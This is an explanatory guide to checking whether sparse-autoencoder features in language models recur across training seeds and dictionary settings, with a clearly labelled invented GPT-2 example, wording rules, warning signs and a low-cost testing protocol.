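The right-hand column describes an invented feature in GPT-2 small. None of its numbers come from a real experiment.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
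| **Claim and type** | Feature 5,210 of a layer-8 dictionary, active on cooking quantities such as "200 g of flour", is a stable unit. No causal claim. |
| **Pass rule, and when the team fixed it** | A match in at least 9 of 10 new seeds at the original setting. Registered on 3 March, before the new training runs. |
| **Choices varied** | Starting weights; dictionary size (8,192, 16,384 or 32,768); k (32, 64 or 128) |
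| **Choices held fixed** | Layer, TopK, 1 billion training tokens and their order |
| **Independent trainings** | 34 new SAEs, each with its own seed: 10 at the original setting (16,384 features, k = 64) and 3 at each of the other 8 combinations |
| **Matching rule** | Nearest neighbour, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 and an activation correlation of at least 0.7 on new text |
| **Null baseline** | Best cosine among random vectors: about 0.14. Median of 100 control features: a match in 6 of 10 new seeds at the original setting. |
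| **Result at the original setting** | 10 of 10 (95% interval 0.69 to 1). Passed. |
| **Result by dictionary size** | 8,192: 9 of 9. 16,384: 16 of 16. 32,768: 4 of 9. |
| **Result by sparsity setting** | k = 32: 8 of 9. k = 64: 14 of 16. k = 128: 7 of 9. |
| **Labelling and agreement** | Two people, blind to the seed, judged the original, its 29 matches and 30 control features. They agreed on 57 of 60 (kappa 0.90). |
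| **Failures** | No match in 5 runs, all with 32,768 features. In 4 of them, separate features for metric and US units together covered the original's tokens. The team added this check afterwards. |
| **Released files** | All 35 SAEs, their seeds, the text samples, the code, every cosine and the raw ratings |

Without the row for held-fixed choices, readers can't tell which choices were never tested and which were tested and made no difference. In this example, nobody knows whether the feature would recur in a ReLU SAE. The feature matched in all 10 new seeds, while a typical control feature matched in 6, so this one is more stable than most, but recurring in some seeds is common.

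### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One dictionary | "We found a feature for cooking quantities in one dictionary." |
| The same dictionary, tested on new text | "In this dictionary, the feature also picks out cooking quantities in new text." |
| Matches in 5 of 5 new seeds | "The feature recurred in all five new seeds at this setting." |
| Matches in 36 of 36 new seeds | "The feature recurs in at least 90% of seeds at this setting, with 95% confidence." |
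| The same role in every seed, but different decoder vectors | "Every new dictionary had a feature for cooking quantities, though not the same one." |
| One dictionary at each of three sizes | "We found a match at three dictionary sizes, with one seed each." |
| Matches in nearly all of several seeds at every combination | "The feature recurs across seeds, with 8,192 to 32,768 features and k from 32 to 128." |
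| The same, plus an intervention that beats control features in every dictionary | "Removing the feature also makes units of measurement less likely in every dictionary we tested." |

When there are few runs, "recurred in five seeds" is safer than "recurs across seeds", because the present tense implies that another team would find the same thing.

The wording in the second-to-last row doesn't fit the invented feature, which usually failed to recur at the largest dictionary size. An accurate summary would be "The feature recurred in all 25 new dictionaries with 8,192 or 16,384 features, and in 4 of 9 with 32,768."

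### Warning signs for readers

Researchers may list a seed without having tested any others. The seed that Ronge and colleagues list, 16, is a setting for text generation, not SAE training. Readers should check how many dictionaries were trained separately and whether their starting weights differed.

There is reason to suspect that a threshold was chosen after the fact if the report gives no date for the choice, no precedent and no results for nearby values. Tajfar and Tajfar tested a proposed rule about how small networks divide their dimensions among features. Leaving out features whose vectors were shorter than a threshold reversed the conclusion for 2 of 12 networks.

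**Only average scores.** A paper making a claim about one feature should report that feature's result in every run.

Hand-picked features are fine as illustrations, but the paper should report how many features the team examined and how it chose the ones shown.

Readers should ask what result would have counted against the claim, because some tests couldn't have failed. Patil and colleagues identified two such tests in their own setting. The first shuffles a concept's values across points in space and time, which destroys its smoothness. Every concept beat that baseline easily, so they didn't use it. The second removes a feature from the last hidden layer and maps where the output changes. The output is a linear function of that layer, so the map always has the same shape as the feature's activations. The correlation between the two was 1.000000, which isn't evidence that the feature matters.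 Interventions at earlier layers don't have this problem.

A missing file can also be a warning sign. Bai and colleagues found that one paper's published repository had no code for two of the paper's analyses, so nobody could have rerun them from the released files.

### When full testing costs too much

Few teams could train 36 dictionaries with millions of features each to show that one feature recurs in at least 90% of seeds. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive testing becomes prohibitively expensive for the largest models. The expense is a good reason not to require the full template for every paper, but it doesn't justify stronger wording than the evidence supports.

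The objection is also much weaker for small models. Melander and colleagues needed about four hours to compute the neurons' effects in all 16 layers, but only three to seven minutes to train an SAE on one layer. Ten more seeds for one layer would have added an hour or two. Even with a large model, a team can run the model once and train several SAEs on the same stream of activations.

Méloux and colleagues point out that many null tests also need little compute. Shuffling labels or randomly rotating a layer's activations takes at most one pass through the model, and 20 such tests can be enough. If the real score beats all 20 null scores, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. These tests only check the analysis of an existing dictionary, so they can't show whether a new training run would produce the same feature.

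A minimum version for a large model could be:

1. Write down the claim and the pass rule before training anything new.
2. Train two more SAEs at the original setting, with different starting weights.
3. Put 20 control features through the same matching procedure.
4. Run 20 cheap null tests for the main score.
5. Use published dictionaries, where they exist, to try other sizes and sparsity levels.
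6. Report every result, and use the wording that the evidence supports.

Two new runs can show that a feature is fragile, but not that it is stable. A feature that reappears 10% of the time has a 1% chance of matching in both runs, but one that reappears half the time still has a 25% chance. If two full-size runs would take too much compute, the team could train five dictionaries an eighth of the size, which together would take a little over half the compute of one full-size SAE, not counting the compute for running the model. The result would apply only to the smaller size, where the feature may be broader. A team that can't train any new SAEs can still publish the feature as "found in one dictionary".

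### Robust findings can still be wrong

A finding can recur under every setting because every test repeats the same mistake. For example, a feature that activates on the string "coff" might appear in every new dictionary, and people who saw only its strongest examples might label it a coffee feature each time. The label would be wrong even if the results matched across all seeds and labellers. Testing the feature on "coffin" would reveal the mistake.

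The measurement can also be wrong, and running more seeds won't reveal that. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors repeat the experiment with new seeds and prompts and get similar results, then notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". Suppose an intervention raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.3, while the probability of "not urgent" rises from 0.4 to 0.6. "Not urgent" is still twice as likely, so the intervention hasn't changed the model's decision.

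Even a correctly labelled feature may describe information that the model contains but doesn't use. Ronge and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept appears and changing it alters the concept's role in the output. Finding a feature in several dictionaries supports at most the first condition.

Interventions can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues warn that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. If a team removes a feature and the behaviour doesn't change, the model may normally use that feature, with another pathway taking over when it is removed. The team could get the same result in every dictionary and still be wrong to conclude that the feature plays no part in the behaviour.
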